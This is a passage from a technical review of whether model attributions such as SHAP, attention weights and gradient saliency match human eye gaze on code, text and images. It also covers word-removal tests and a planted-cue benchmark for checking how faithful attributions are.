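The selection also left almost only cases with strong positive or negative correlations, so the analysis mostly compared methods where SHAP scores matched gaze with methods where they ran opposite to it. Using all 408 cases would include the weaker correlations and make the test more sensitive, though summaries of the same method aren't independent. An analysis should also allow for differences between models, because the ratings show that NCS wrote worse summaries than the other five set-ups.

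### Why the six models agree with each other

The models' SHAP scores correlated well with one another, and Li and colleagues think this makes sense because all six set-ups use transformers. The scores could also agree because the models all depend on the same informative parts of the code, and the scoring procedure could have created some of the agreement.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were available only as services, so the SHAP software needed a similarity model to score their output. Li and colleagues treated every model as a black box and used the default implementation, but they don't identify the similarity model or say whether all six set-ups shared one. If all six shared a similarity model whose scores changed sharply whenever a rare name disappeared from a summary, code containing rare names would get high SHAP scores in every set-up, even if the summarizers differed in other ways.

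SHAP's grouping of tokens could have a similar effect. If the software left the same groups unsplit for every model, units in the same group would have similar scores in all six lists. Coarse groups would also weaken the correlation with gaze.

The paper doesn't settle whether any of this happened. StarCoder and Code Llama are open models, so researchers could compute their SHAP scores twice, once from each model's own log odds and once through a similarity model, and check whether agreement is lower with the log odds. They could also replace the summarizer with a trivial program that returns the first line of its input. If that program's scores agree with GPT-4's about as well as StarCoder's do, researchers can learn little about language models from the agreement.

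Whatever the cause, the models' scores are so similar that if one model's don't match the programmers' fixations, the others' probably won't either. The six failed comparisons with gaze are therefore not independent.

### Which parts of the code differ

Li and colleagues also sorted the units into 18 categories and compared the share of focus that models and programmers gave to each. The models relied more than the programmers did on comments, return values, literals (values written directly in the code) and assignments, and less on method calls and on variables and methods defined elsewhere in the program.

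These are relative differences, which can make small categories look important. If programmers give a category 1% of their fixation time and the models give it 2% of their total score, the difference is 100%. If the figures are 20% and 21%, the difference is 5%.

The pattern makes sense if gaze partly measures difficulty. Comments often state in plain English what the code does, so a model can get much of its summary from them, and a programmer can read them quickly. A call to a method defined elsewhere is harder because the programmer has to guess what the missing code does. The programmer may look at the call for a long time and learn little that belongs in the summary.

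Models seem to give method calls less weight than programmers do if we measure with SHAP, but more if we measure with attention weights. Su and McMillan describe a long-observed tendency of neural networks to attend heavily to the names of called methods, while programmers mostly read the inputs to the call. In one of their examples, people spent little time on the method name "compareTo", although a version of their model predicted that they would look at it fairly often.

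### Comparisons that use attention weights

Attention weights match programmers better than SHAP scores in several studies, but the result depends heavily on which weights the researchers choose.

In *Thinking Like a Developer?*, Pradel (2023) describes a study that he and Matteo Paltenghi published in 2021. They blurred the code on the screen so people had to move the mouse or cursor over words to read them, and they recorded which words each person revealed. They collected 1,508 records from 91 participants on 250 Java methods. People and models both had to suggest a name for a method after seeing its body.

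Both models, a convolutional network and a transformer, had regular attention and copy attention, which selects words to copy directly into the output. The transformer's regular attention had a correlation of −0.20 with programmers' attention, and its copy attention had a correlation of 0.47. For the convolutional network, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.49. Whether a model's attention appears to match programmers' attention on the same task can therefore depend on which of the model's attention weights are compared.

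All four correlations were higher for methods whose names the models predicted fairly accurately. The correlation for the transformer's copy attention rose to 0.55. Pradel concludes that more human-like predictions are more accurate, but methods that are easy to name could produce the same pattern. If a method's body contains the obvious word for its name, a person will look at that word, and a model can copy it.

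In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues used a real eye tracker to record 92 sessions in which 25 developers answered questions about code, such as whether two parts of a program could wait for each other forever. Three language models answered the same questions. The median correlation between a developer's gaze and a model's attention weights was 0.23 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mainly on ordinary text. The median correlation between two developers' gazes was 0.53.

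These figures compare individual developers with a model instead of averaging over readers first, so noise lowers them more than in Li and colleagues' study. InCoder was the only model for which agreement was significantly higher when both the developer and the model were correct than when both were wrong.

Paltenghi and colleagues also tried to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their best method traces how attention moves from one layer of CodeGen to the next, and it reached a median correlation of 0.50 with the developers' movements. A baseline that favours nearby lines, without using the content of the code, reached 0.49. Developers mostly move to nearby lines, so a method can score well here even if the model and the developer rely on different parts of the code.

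*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023) studied bug fixing, again with blurred code. In 98 sessions, 27 developers tried to repair 16 short Java programs. The attention weights of two repair models, SequenceR and Recoder, correlated with the developers' focus at 0.35 and 0.44, not far below the 0.56 between developers. But the developers fixed the bug correctly in 67.3% of their attempts, while fewer than 3% of the models' suggestions were correct.

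It seems that a model's attention can match people's fairly well even when the model is almost useless at the task. One likely reason is that Huber and colleagues highlighted the buggy line for the developers and gave its location to the models. A baseline that assigns all its attention to that line might therefore also correlate with the developers' focus. The models also differed greatly in strategy, which the overall correlations don't show. SequenceR gave 67.1% of its attention to the buggy line and Recoder only 12.7%, compared with 36.8% for the developers.

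| Study | Task | Measure of human focus | Measure of model focus | Human-model correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Summarizing methods | Fixations | SHAP | −0.33 to 0.01 (averages of significant correlations) |
| Pradel | Naming methods | Revealing blurred code | Regular attention | −0.20 and 0.08 |
| Pradel | Naming methods | Revealing blurred code | Copy attention | 0.47 and 0.49 |
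| Paltenghi and colleagues | Answering questions | Fixations | Attention weights | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Huber and colleagues | Fixing bugs | Revealing blurred code | Attention weights | 0.35 and 0.44 |

The table can't show that attention weights are better than SHAP, even at matching human focus. The studies differ in their tasks, models and ways of recording that focus, and the highest correlations come from blurred code, which makes people choose deliberately what to reveal.

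Newer work on code mostly tries to predict gaze or train models on it, as in *EyeMulator* (2025) and *EyeLayer* (2026). Su and McMillan trained a small language model on eye-tracking data until its attention matched programmers' gaze slightly better than the programmers matched one another. They gave the model the list of words people had fixated, so it only had to predict how long people looked at each. Because they trained the attention weights to match gaze, the match isn't evidence that the weights explain the model's output.

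They also had GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 predict the sequence of words that programmers look at, using data from the 27-programmer study. When the programmers were reading, only 4% or 5% of the words in the models' five-word predictions were correct, compared with 22% for the model trained on gaze. This measures how well a language model can predict where programmers look, not which code it uses when it writes a summary.

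### Words that programmers marked as important

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, come closest to comparing SHAP with other measures on equal terms. They had six models, including GPT-4 and CodeGen, write code from 1,138 short descriptions of Python tasks, then scored the words of each description with up to twelve methods.

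Their "programmer attention" data comes from manual labels, not an eye tracker. Two of the researchers marked the words they considered important for solving each task, and a third checked a sample. On average, about 7 words out of 30 were marked.

Kou and colleagues tested two methods that alter the input. They ran SHAP with 50 altered versions of each description. BERT masking replaces one word at a time with the word that the language model BERT predicts is most likely there, then measures how much the generated code changes.

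For CodeGen, programmers had marked 51.8% of the five tokens that BERT masking scored highest, 41.8% of the top ten and 36.8% of the top twenty. One would expect this decline if the highest scores tend to fall on marked words. With SHAP, the figures were 33.0%, 32.9% and 33.0%. A random ordering would also give about the same percentage at every cut-off, so SHAP's ranking seems almost unrelated to the marks. For all six models and all three cut-offs, the SHAP figures lie between 32.7% and 34.7%, although the share of tasks the models solved ranged from under 4% to 67%.

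One possible explanation is that 50 altered versions are too few for a description of about 30 words. The scores would then be mostly sampling error, and any model would look much the same. But the scores could also be accurate, and the models could be relying on words that the programmers hadn't marked. Repeating the calculation with new random samples would help distinguish between these explanations.

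BERT masking has an advantage that doesn't depend on the code model. When BERT fills the gap left by "the", it usually puts "the" back. The description is then unchanged, so the generated code should stay the same and "the" gets a score near zero. Programmers rarely mark such words either, so the method can agree with them simply because those words are predictable. Predictability can't be the only factor, because with the same replacements programmers marked only 32.7% of GPT-4's top five tokens. Kou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reason differently from people. It may also be better at recovering the meaning of a description with one wrong word.

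Kou and colleagues showed 22 students eight task descriptions in which each method had highlighted its ten highest-scoring tokens for CodeGen. The students rated how well the highlights matched their own attention on a seven-point scale, giving SHAP an average of 5.13, a gradient method 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. Yet the gradient method had matched the words people marked as important better than SHAP had. Both comparisons measured what people find important, and neither tested which words CodeGen depended on.

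The researchers also examined 211 incorrect programs and judged that attention patterns could explain 57 of the errors. In 25 of those, the model gave the right word a high score but still misunderstood it, and in the other 32, an important word had a low score. They didn't check how often important words had low scores when the code was correct, so it is unclear whether the low scores were related to the errors.

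### Unsuitable scores or different models?

Li and colleagues offer two explanations, that SHAP may be a poor measure or that the models may reason differently from people. Comparisons with other measures don't show which is right, because a measure that matches people more closely isn't necessarily more faithful to the model. The agreement between the six models could mean that SHAP detects something real about them, or it could result from the scoring procedure they share.

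A third possible explanation is that SHAP is accurate and models and programmers use the same code, but fixations mostly reflect which parts are hard to read. The results for comments and calls to unseen methods fit this explanation at least as well as the other two.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the code. Using an open model such as Code Llama, they would select passages where SHAP and gaze disagree, such as comments with high SHAP scores and short fixations, and method calls with low scores and long fixations. They would then replace a comment with a false one, or give a called method a misleading name, and measure how far the log odds of the original summary fall. Masking the same passages would help check the SHAP estimates, but it would partly repeat SHAP's own calculation.

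If false comments change the model's summaries and misleading method names don't, the SHAP scores reflect what the model relies on, and the mismatch comes from how programmers read. If the opposite happens, the scores omit something important. Researchers could also give programmers the same altered methods and see which changes affect their own summaries, to test whether they use different information or just look longer at difficult code.

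## Text reading: model importance scores against fixation durations

On ordinary text, correlations between attributions and gaze have often been above 0.5, a much better match than SHAP scores achieved in Li and colleagues' study of code. But the best-known comparisons on text used attributions other than SHAP, so they can't show that SHAP scores match reading times.

Hollenstein and Beinborn used gradient saliency and, for comparison, attention weights from the model's last layer. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) also used gradient saliency but took the gradient of a different output. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) relied mainly on attention flow, which is a Shapley value only in the sense that any list of numbers is the Shapley value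 of some game. *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) tried saliency, attention flow and attention weights in four languages.

More recently, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to chatbot answers, and *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) extended it to images. Both papers used attention weights.

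| Study | Attribution | Output that the scores refer to | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Gradient saliency | Each word of the sentence, hidden in turn | Read a novel, film reviews and Wikipedia |
| Brandl and colleagues | Attention flow | None in particular | Rated film reviews, looked for relations in Wikipedia sentences |
| Wu and colleagues | Gradient saliency | The correct class in the reader's task | The same two tasks |
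| Morger and colleagues | Saliency, attention flow, attention weights | Hidden words (saliency only) | Read a novel, textbooks and single sentences |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Attention weights | None in particular | Chose between two chatbot answers |
| Christian and colleagues | Attention weights | The words of a caption | Described images |

### Saliency from guessing hidden words

Hollenstein and Beinborn studied BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and two smaller variants, DistilBERT and ALBERT. These models learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The researchers hid the words of a sentence one at a time and computed

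s_ij = ‖∇_{x_j} f_{t_i}(X_i)‖

where X_i is the sentence with token i hidden, f_{t_i} is the model's score for the correct token in that position, and x_j is the vector of token j. The double bars denote the length of the gradient. Adding up s_ij over all the hidden positions i gives the importance of token j. A word therefore scores highly if small changes to its vector have a large effect on the model's guesses.

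A word's importance for predicting another word differs from its importance for classifying the text. "Dull" determines whether the film review is classified as negative, but it may do little to help BERT predict "was".

The gaze data came from ZuCo and from GECO, a corpus for which 14 people read a whole Agatha Christie novel. Hollenstein and Beinborn averaged relative fixation durations over readers, then computed Spearman's correlation between these averages and the model importance scores within each sentence, and averaged the correlations over sentences.

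| Correlation with relative fixation duration | GECO (novel) | ZuCo (reviews and Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, saliency | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| DistilBERT, saliency | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| ALBERT, saliency | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT, last-layer attention | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ALBERT, last-layer attention | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Number of letters in the word | 0.69 | 0.75 |

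Saliency clearly beats last-layer attention, but the number of letters, which takes no model to compute, beats saliency on both corpora.

As a baseline, Hollenstein and Beinborn shuffled the model's scores at random, which reduced the correlation to zero. This rules out chance, but shuffling also breaks any link between the scores and word length, so the baseline can't show whether saliency matches gaze for reasons other than word length. The correlation also varied widely across sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 for ZuCo and 0.39 for GECO, whose sentences are shorter.

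### How much agreement word length would produce

BERT's saliency and fixation duration both rise with word length, so they would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. If length were the only link and the relationships were linear, the expected correlation would be the product of each measure's correlation with length. In ZuCo, length correlates at 0.75 with fixation duration and at 0.72 with BERT's saliency, which gives 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. The observed correlation was 0.68.

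A partial correlation measures the agreement that remains after removing the effect of a third variable. Writing g for gaze, s for saliency and l for length,

r_gs·l = (r_gs − r_gl r_sl) / √((1 − r_gl²)(1 − r_sl²))

For ZuCo this is (0.68 − 0.54) / √(0.4375 × 0.4816), or 0.31.

| | Observed correlation | Expected from length alone | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZuCo | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
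| GECO | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Word frequency could also explain the correlation. Controlling for frequency instead of length leaves a correlation of 0.53 in ZuCo. Hollenstein and Beinborn don't report the correlation between length and frequency, which is needed to control for both, but if it is between −0.5 and −0.7, the remaining correlation is between 0.22 and 0.32.

These figures are rough, because the inputs are averages over many sentences and the formula assumes linear relationships. A proper analysis would compute a partial correlation from the individual words. Controlling for word length might also remove some real agreement, because content words tend to be longer than function words, and a reader and a model could both rely on content words for their meaning. The 0.31 therefore shows that a raw correlation of 0.68 is much weaker evidence than it seems, but not that the rest of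 the agreement is accidental.

BERT has no direct information about how many letters a word has. Its saliency scores probably increase with length partly because long words tend to be rare, and partly because tokenizers split them into pieces. Wu and colleagues and Morger and colleagues both add up the scores of a word's pieces, so a word split into three pieces gets the sum of three scores. Similarly, a long word would get more fixations than a short one even if the eye landed at random.

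*Every word counts* (2022) treats comparisons like these as a way to interpret models and measure their "cognitive plausibility". It also aims to examine how the match varies with the reader's vocabulary, age and tendency to skip words. If readers differ in how often they skip words, the length effect will also differ in strength, and that alone could make a model match one reader better than another.

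### Attention flow against simpler predictors

The 2022 study by Brandl and colleagues compared attention flow with better baselines, the E-Z Reader simulation and each word's rarity in a large collection of British English. It used ZuCo recordings of 12 native English speakers who rated 400 sentences from film reviews and looked for relations, such as who worked for whom, in 407 Wikipedia sentences.

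| Correlation with total fixation time, averaged over sentences | Rating reviews | Finding relations |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| BERT trained on the task, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On reviews, word rarity and E-Z Reader did slightly better than any of the transformers. On Wikipedia sentences, BERT did best. T5 and RoBERTa, two transformers trained on more data than BERT, did no better than word rarity in either task.

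Within word classes, attention flow correlated only weakly with gaze in the reviews, at 0.16 for nouns, 0.16 for verbs and 0.12 for proper nouns. Most of the overall match must therefore come from differences between classes, such as giving nouns higher scores than words like "the". In the film review, such a score would correctly rank "dull" above "was" but would be a poor guide to whether "dull" should rank above other content words. E-Z Reader's correlations varied much less between classes.

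Attention flow from the first layer alone matched gaze as well as flow through all 12 layers, at 0.63 for reviews. BERT's first layer works on the vectors of individual words, before the model mixes in context. A word's identity and position therefore seem enough to produce nearly all of the agreement, even without the later layers, which use the rest of the sentence.

Brandl and colleagues also compared attention flow with fixations on 48 Wikipedia sentences that people read both normally and while looking for relations. After BERT was trained to find relations, its attention flow had a correlation of 0.67 with normal reading and 0.61 with task reading. If attention flow tracked what matters for the task, it should have matched task reading better. Word rarity also correlated more with normal reading (0.58) than with task reading (0.49). Attention flow seems to capture general reading habits,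 but not how reading changes when people have a specific task.

### Does training on the task help?

Brandl and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT, which means training it further on a particular task, hardly changed its match with gaze. Wu and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning usually improved the match, and concluded that task specificity "plays a crucial role".

Wu and colleagues objected to hiding words because readers see the whole sentence. They gave each model the full text once and computed the gradient of its score for the correct class, for example "negative" for a negative review. The resulting importance scores therefore relate to the same task the person was doing. They tested seven models, each in three versions: untrained with random weights, pre-trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned. The table gives separate averages for the four BERT-type models, which process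 text in both directions, and the three left-to-right models.

| Average correlation with relative fixation duration | Untrained | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating reviews, BERT-type models | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Rating reviews, left-to-right models | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Finding relations, BERT-type models | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Finding relations, left-to-right models | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

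Fine-tuning on reviews raised the standard-sized BERT's correlation from 0.55 to 0.61, the highest correlation, while the larger BERT's fell from 0.59 to 0.57. Pre-training accounts for most of the correlation in every row. Fine-tuning adds about 0.02 for BERT-type models, the only type that Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned and compared through attention flow. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

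The remaining difference makes sense given how each attribution is computed. Attention flow depends only on attention weights, which fine-tuning hardly changes in the earlier layers. The gradient depends on the classification, which fine-tuning changes completely. A pre-trained model has never learned the classes, so the layer that outputs them normally starts with random weights. In that case, the saliency of the pre-trained versions explains a meaningless output. An improvement after fine-tuning could then come simply from the output becoming meaningful, without the model reading more like a person doing the task.

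Testing whether the match is specific to the task would require gaze data from people reading the same sentences without a task, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. They also compute the scores for the correct class even when the model would choose another one. This is slightly odd for explaining a model, because the scores then explain an answer the model didn't give.

The untrained models are a useful baseline. The untrained BERT reached 0.24 on reviews, even though its random weights contain no information about English. Its tokenizer may be responsible, since it was designed using real text to keep common words whole and split rare ones, and summing the scores of the pieces gives split words higher scores. But this can't fully explain the result, because the untrained RoBERTa, whose tokenizer also splits rare words, reached only 0.04.

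The larger BERT and RoBERTa classified texts more accurately than the standard BERT, but their importance scores had lower correlations with gaze. The models' scores also didn't match the gaze of accurate human readers better than that of inaccurate ones.

### Averages and single readers

BERT's correlation of 0.61 comes from comparing its importance scores with the average of all readers. When Wu and colleagues compared the scores with each reader separately, the correlations averaged only 0.41. They take this to mean that models are closer to average human processing than to individual habits.

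Averaging alone would produce a difference like this. If a score correlates at r₁ with single readers, who correlate with one another at ρ, its expected correlation with the average of k readers is

r_k = r₁ √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The correlation with BERT rises from 0.41 for single readers to 0.61 for the average of 12 readers, which implies a correlation between readers (ρ) of about 0.40, typical of the agreement between programmers reading code. The reliability of the 12-reader average is then about 0.89, so a perfect attribution could still reach a correlation of about √0.89, or 0.94, despite the noise in the gaze data. Noise can explain why single readers match BERT less well than the group does, but not why the group's correlation is 0.61 instead of close to 1.

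The number of letters gains from averaging too, so a higher correlation with the group average is no sign of a deeper similarity.

### Four languages

Morger and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT models for English, Dutch, German and Russian. Saliency, attention flow and first-layer attention mostly correlated with gaze at 0.5 or more, while last-layer attention correlated less strongly. German had the highest correlations, at about 0.8.

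The German results reflect the texts more than the language. The German readers read passages from university physics and biology textbooks, which were full of long technical words, and the number of letters correlated with their reading times at 0.85. Results were similar for English and Dutch readers of the same novel, but differed between English readers of the novel and English readers of reviews and Wikipedia.

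For Russian text, word frequency correlated much more strongly with a Russian BERT model's saliency (−0.78) than with reading time (−0.51). Saliency can exaggerate the frequency effect found in readers, so finding the same effect in both doesn't guarantee a close match.

Morger and colleagues also tried to separate these influences with a regression over all the words in a corpus. The share of variation in people's relative reading times that length and frequency together explained ranged from 14% for the English novel to 49% for Russian. Model scores explained considerably more, and adding length improved the prediction further. This appears to be good evidence that the models capture something beyond length and frequency.

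However, each word's human figure is its share of the sentence's total reading time. The average share is 20% in a five-word sentence and 2% in a 50-word one. Attention scores also behave roughly like shares, so they are larger in short sentences. A method that gave every word in a sentence an equal share would therefore predict much of the variation in the human figures without ranking any word above another. Word length and frequency lack this advantage because they are not shares of a sentence's total.

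This may explain why last-layer attention, which is often nearly uniform, accounted for more variation than saliency in the regression even though it had the weakest rank correlations within sentences. Comparing words only with others in the same sentence, or adding sentence length to the regression, would show whether this explanation is right.

### Chatbot answers and newer language models

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues made the comparison using a task closer to how people use language models now. Their 24 participants read a question and two chatbot answers, then chose the better answer. The models ranged from BERT to Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and included reward models, which developers train to predict the answers people will prefer.

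BERT-type models matched gaze better than left-to-right models, as they did on average in Wu and colleagues' study. Llama 3 and 3.1 matched gaze less well than the older Llama 2. Training models to follow instructions or predict preferences didn't consistently improve the match, and the plain version of Llama 3.1 generally did better than its instruction-following version and a reward model built on it. *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, a master's thesis that used raw attention, attention flow and saliency, also reports lower correlations for a left-to-right model.

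The scoring method may put left-to-right models at a disadvantage. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues add up the attention each token receives. In a left-to-right model, the first word of a 50-word answer can receive attention from all 50 positions, but the last word can receive it only from itself. Early words therefore tend to get high totals regardless of where people look. Hollenstein and Beinborn warned of a similar bias in applying their saliency method to such models. A fairer method would divide each total by the number of positions that could contribute to it.

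There are other reasons for caution. In the main comparison, the models received only the answer, while the participants had already read the question. For each model, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported the layer that matched gaze best, and the maximum of many noisy correlations tends to be too high. Total reading time also correlated with word length at 0.43, so some of the agreement could again come from length.

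Some correlations were higher for preferred answers, especially with left-to-right models. Participants spent more time per word on rejected answers, which had fewer and slightly shorter words. The difference could reflect how people judge a bad answer, or just the different mix of words.

*Probing for Reading Times* (2026) predicts reading times directly from a model's internal representations, using a regression at each layer. The regression can use any information in a word's representation that helps to predict gaze, whether or not that information affects the model's output, so this isn't an attribution. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, the representations still often predicted reading times no better than single numbers such as surprisal.

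### Looking at images

Image studies have an equivalent of the word-length problem, because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. Christian and colleagues recorded the fixations of 49 people viewing 200 photographs. One group described each scene, and the other described what somebody in the photograph was paying attention to. The researchers trained four captioning models on the same tasks and compared their attention weights with the fixations.

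Each result is a percentage of a human upper bound, the average correlation between two participants. That correlation was only about 0.25 for describing scenes and 0.27 for the social task. A prediction that averages over many people can match a participant better than another individual does, so the bound isn't a true ceiling.

| Percentage of the human upper bound | Describing scenes | Social task |
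|---|---|---|
| Best of the four trained models | 89 | 89 |
| Average of where people looked in the other photographs | 94 | 74 |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 80 | 98 |
| Molmo, a large pre-trained model | 94 | 86 |

The average fixation map does not depend on what is in the photograph, yet it outperformed all four trained models on the description task. On the social task, just marking where the people were outperformed every model.

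Christian and colleagues then controlled for viewers' general preference for the centre of the image, much as the partial correlation above controlled for word length. With the average map held constant and the upper bound recalculated in the same way, the best trained model fell from 89% to 54% of the upper bound on the description task and from 89% to 68% on the social task. All four models still matched gaze better than chance. Molmo fell only from 94% to 89% on the description task, so little of its agreement there comes from the preference for the centre. A comparison on text would need a similar result to show that an attribution matches readers' fixations beyond the effect of word length.

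The models with the best raw match used an LSTM, an older type of network, to write the captions. They spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches of the image, while human fixations covered the equivalent of about 18 to 26 patches. Spearman's correlation ignores this difference because it uses only ranks. The models that wrote captions with a transformer had more concentrated attention but matched the locations of people's fixations less well.

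*HumanVQA*, also from 2026, includes an attribution closer to SHAP. It covers random parts of an image 2,000 times and records the model's score for the correct answer each time. A region's importance is the average score over the versions where it was visible. Like a Shapley value, this measures a region's effect in many combinations with others, but it differs in giving every combination the same weight, so versions with about half the image visible dominate the average.

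The gaze data came from webcam recordings of 20 people, whose gaze was more concentrated when they saw the question before the image. Attributions were also concentrated in two models that process the image and question together, but diffuse in two that process them separately. This similarity may suggest that knowing the question has the same effect on people and models, but it doesn't establish that.

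A larger comparison of 11 models doesn't support this. Two versions of Qwen2.5 had the most concentrated attributions, but among the other nine, models that process the image and question together did not differ consistently from those that process them separately. The study compares spread, not overlap, so a model's attributions and a person's fixations could get similar results even if they fell on opposite sides of the image.

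The attributions that Shankar and colleagues computed favoured the cake more after "eat" than after "move". A preference for the centre can't explain this difference, since the picture was the same. The words alone can't explain it either, because comparing them with the picture's object labels, without using the image, produced almost no shift. But the predicted disappearance of the effect at the word "cake" was statistically significant for only one of the four models taken individually. The study also compared attributions with a published pattern of gaze, not with recordings of individual fixations.

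## Experiments that remove words or train models on gaze

Researchers usually use a removal test to find out which words a model's output depends on. They rank the words, delete them in order from the top, and record the output after each deletion. They can also start with a blank text and add the words in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, deleting the first few words should change the output a lot, and adding them to a blank text should almost restore the original output.

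In word-removal experiments, researchers can also rank words by fixation time instead of attribution score, to test directly whether a model depends on the words that readers look at.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues' 2020 benchmark for explanations, ERASER, popularized two measures for such tests. For a model's output f(x) and the k highest-ranked words,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

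sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k words)

If a ranking is faithful, removing its top words should lower the model's output substantially (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should nearly reproduce the output (low sufficiency).

The model gave the film review "The plot was surprisingly dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability fell to 0.35 without "dull" and to 0.80 without "surprisingly". Suppose the probability is 0.80 when only "dull" is visible and 0.45 when only "surprisingly" is visible.

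| Invented example, k = 1 | Top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by attribution | dull | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Ranking by fixation time | surprisingly | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 |

At k = 1, the ranking by attribution does much better on both measures, although Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.9. The rankings differ only in the order of the top two words, but the scores at k = 1 depend only on which word is ranked first. At k = 2, both rankings select the same words and get the same scores. Researchers therefore usually try several values of k, or plot the output as they remove words.

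### The trouble with deleted words

As with masking, removing a word may change the output because the model lost evidence, or only because the altered text is unusual. A removal test can miss this problem in Shapley values because both rely on incomplete texts. Suppose a model returns 0.5 for any sentence that ends in a placeholder, whatever the last word was. In "The plot was surprisingly dull today", "today" would then get a high Shapley value. A removal test with the same placeholder would confirm the score, even if "today" has no effect on the model's output in any real sentence.

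Removal tests can also favour one attribution method by design. At k = 1, comprehensiveness is the leave-one-out score of the top-ranked word, so no other method can beat leave-one-out if the test and leave-one-out use the same placeholder for removed words.

### Planting a cue

One way to avoid these problems is to build a model whose reliance on certain words is known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting artificial cues in the training data.

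They took film reviews and online comments, copied some of them, and inserted a made-up token, #0 or #1, at a random place in each copy. The token determined the copy's label, whatever the text said. They then trained a model on the original texts and the altered copies together. A faithful attribution for a text containing #0 should rank #0 highest.

They also used two harder cues. In one, #0 or #1 determined the label only if a third token was present. In the other, both tokens were present and the label depended on which came first. For these cues, they inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't rely on one token alone to predict the label.

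To check that the models had learned the cues, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts whose labels depended entirely on a cue. These models all got at least 99.7% right, whereas models trained only on the original data got 50%, the chance level. Learning the cues lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

They scored each attribution method by precision, the share of the top k tokens that belong to the cue, and by rank, the position of the lowest-ranked cue token. If a cue has two tokens and a method ranks them first and fifth, its precision with k = 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

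Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Results could depend heavily on details such as whether a method explained the probability or the raw score behind it. The paper also shows that methods can disagree widely on an ordinary review. For one BERT model, a gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two other methods gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score.

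Bastings and colleagues didn't test Shapley values. The closest method they tested was LIME, which, like KernelSHAP, masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the results. LIME weights those sets differently, though, so its results may not carry over to SHAP. The protocol would suit SHAP well, because deleting a planted token leaves a review of the kind the model saw in training. SHAP would still mask other words along with the planted token, and the protocol could show whether that distorts the scores.

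Like the artificial data of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, this task has a known answer because it is partly artificial. A method that finds #0 might still miss a model's reliance on many weak hints spread over a paragraph. Some natural cues are nearly as simple, though. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment models that learned to largely ignore a film review if it contained a rating like "3 out of 10".

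Gaze couldn't replace the known answer in such a test. Readers would probably stare at the token #0 because it is strange and skip a short, common word, even though a model could use either equally well as its cue.

### Adding words in the order of gaze

Brandl and colleagues found correlations between attention flow and gaze that were mostly above 0.5, and they also ran a removal test on gaze itself. They used BERT models fine-tuned to rate film reviews or find relations in Wikipedia sentences. They started with no words, added the words of each sentence in a given order, and tracked the probability of the correct label, which rises quickly if the order is good.

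The best orders came from two small networks trained from scratch on the same tasks. Brandl and colleagues scored words for these networks with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. On the review task, the order from human gaze did about as well as the one from E-Z Reader. On the relation task, gaze ranked just below the small networks and above attention flow from every transformer.

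The result for relations suggests that BERT depends on many of the words that readers look at when they search for a relation. Names probably explain much of this, because nearly every method tended to select proper nouns first in that task, and it is hard to tell who worked for whom without them. In reviews, one of the small networks favoured adjectives, whereas most other methods started with nouns. In the invented review, that network would start with "dull" and the others with "plot".

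The small networks did best, which is odd because their scores describe their own behaviour, not BERT's. Their ranking of words presumably carries over to BERT because all the models learned from the same kind of labelled examples, in which the same words were informative. A good result in this test therefore shows that BERT's output responds to the chosen words, but not that the scores came from anything BERT does.

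Tracking the correct label also favours human-like orders. If one word causes BERT to predict the wrong label, a faithful order adds that word early and lowers the probability of the correct label, which counts as a bad result. Tracking BERT's predicted label would avoid this.

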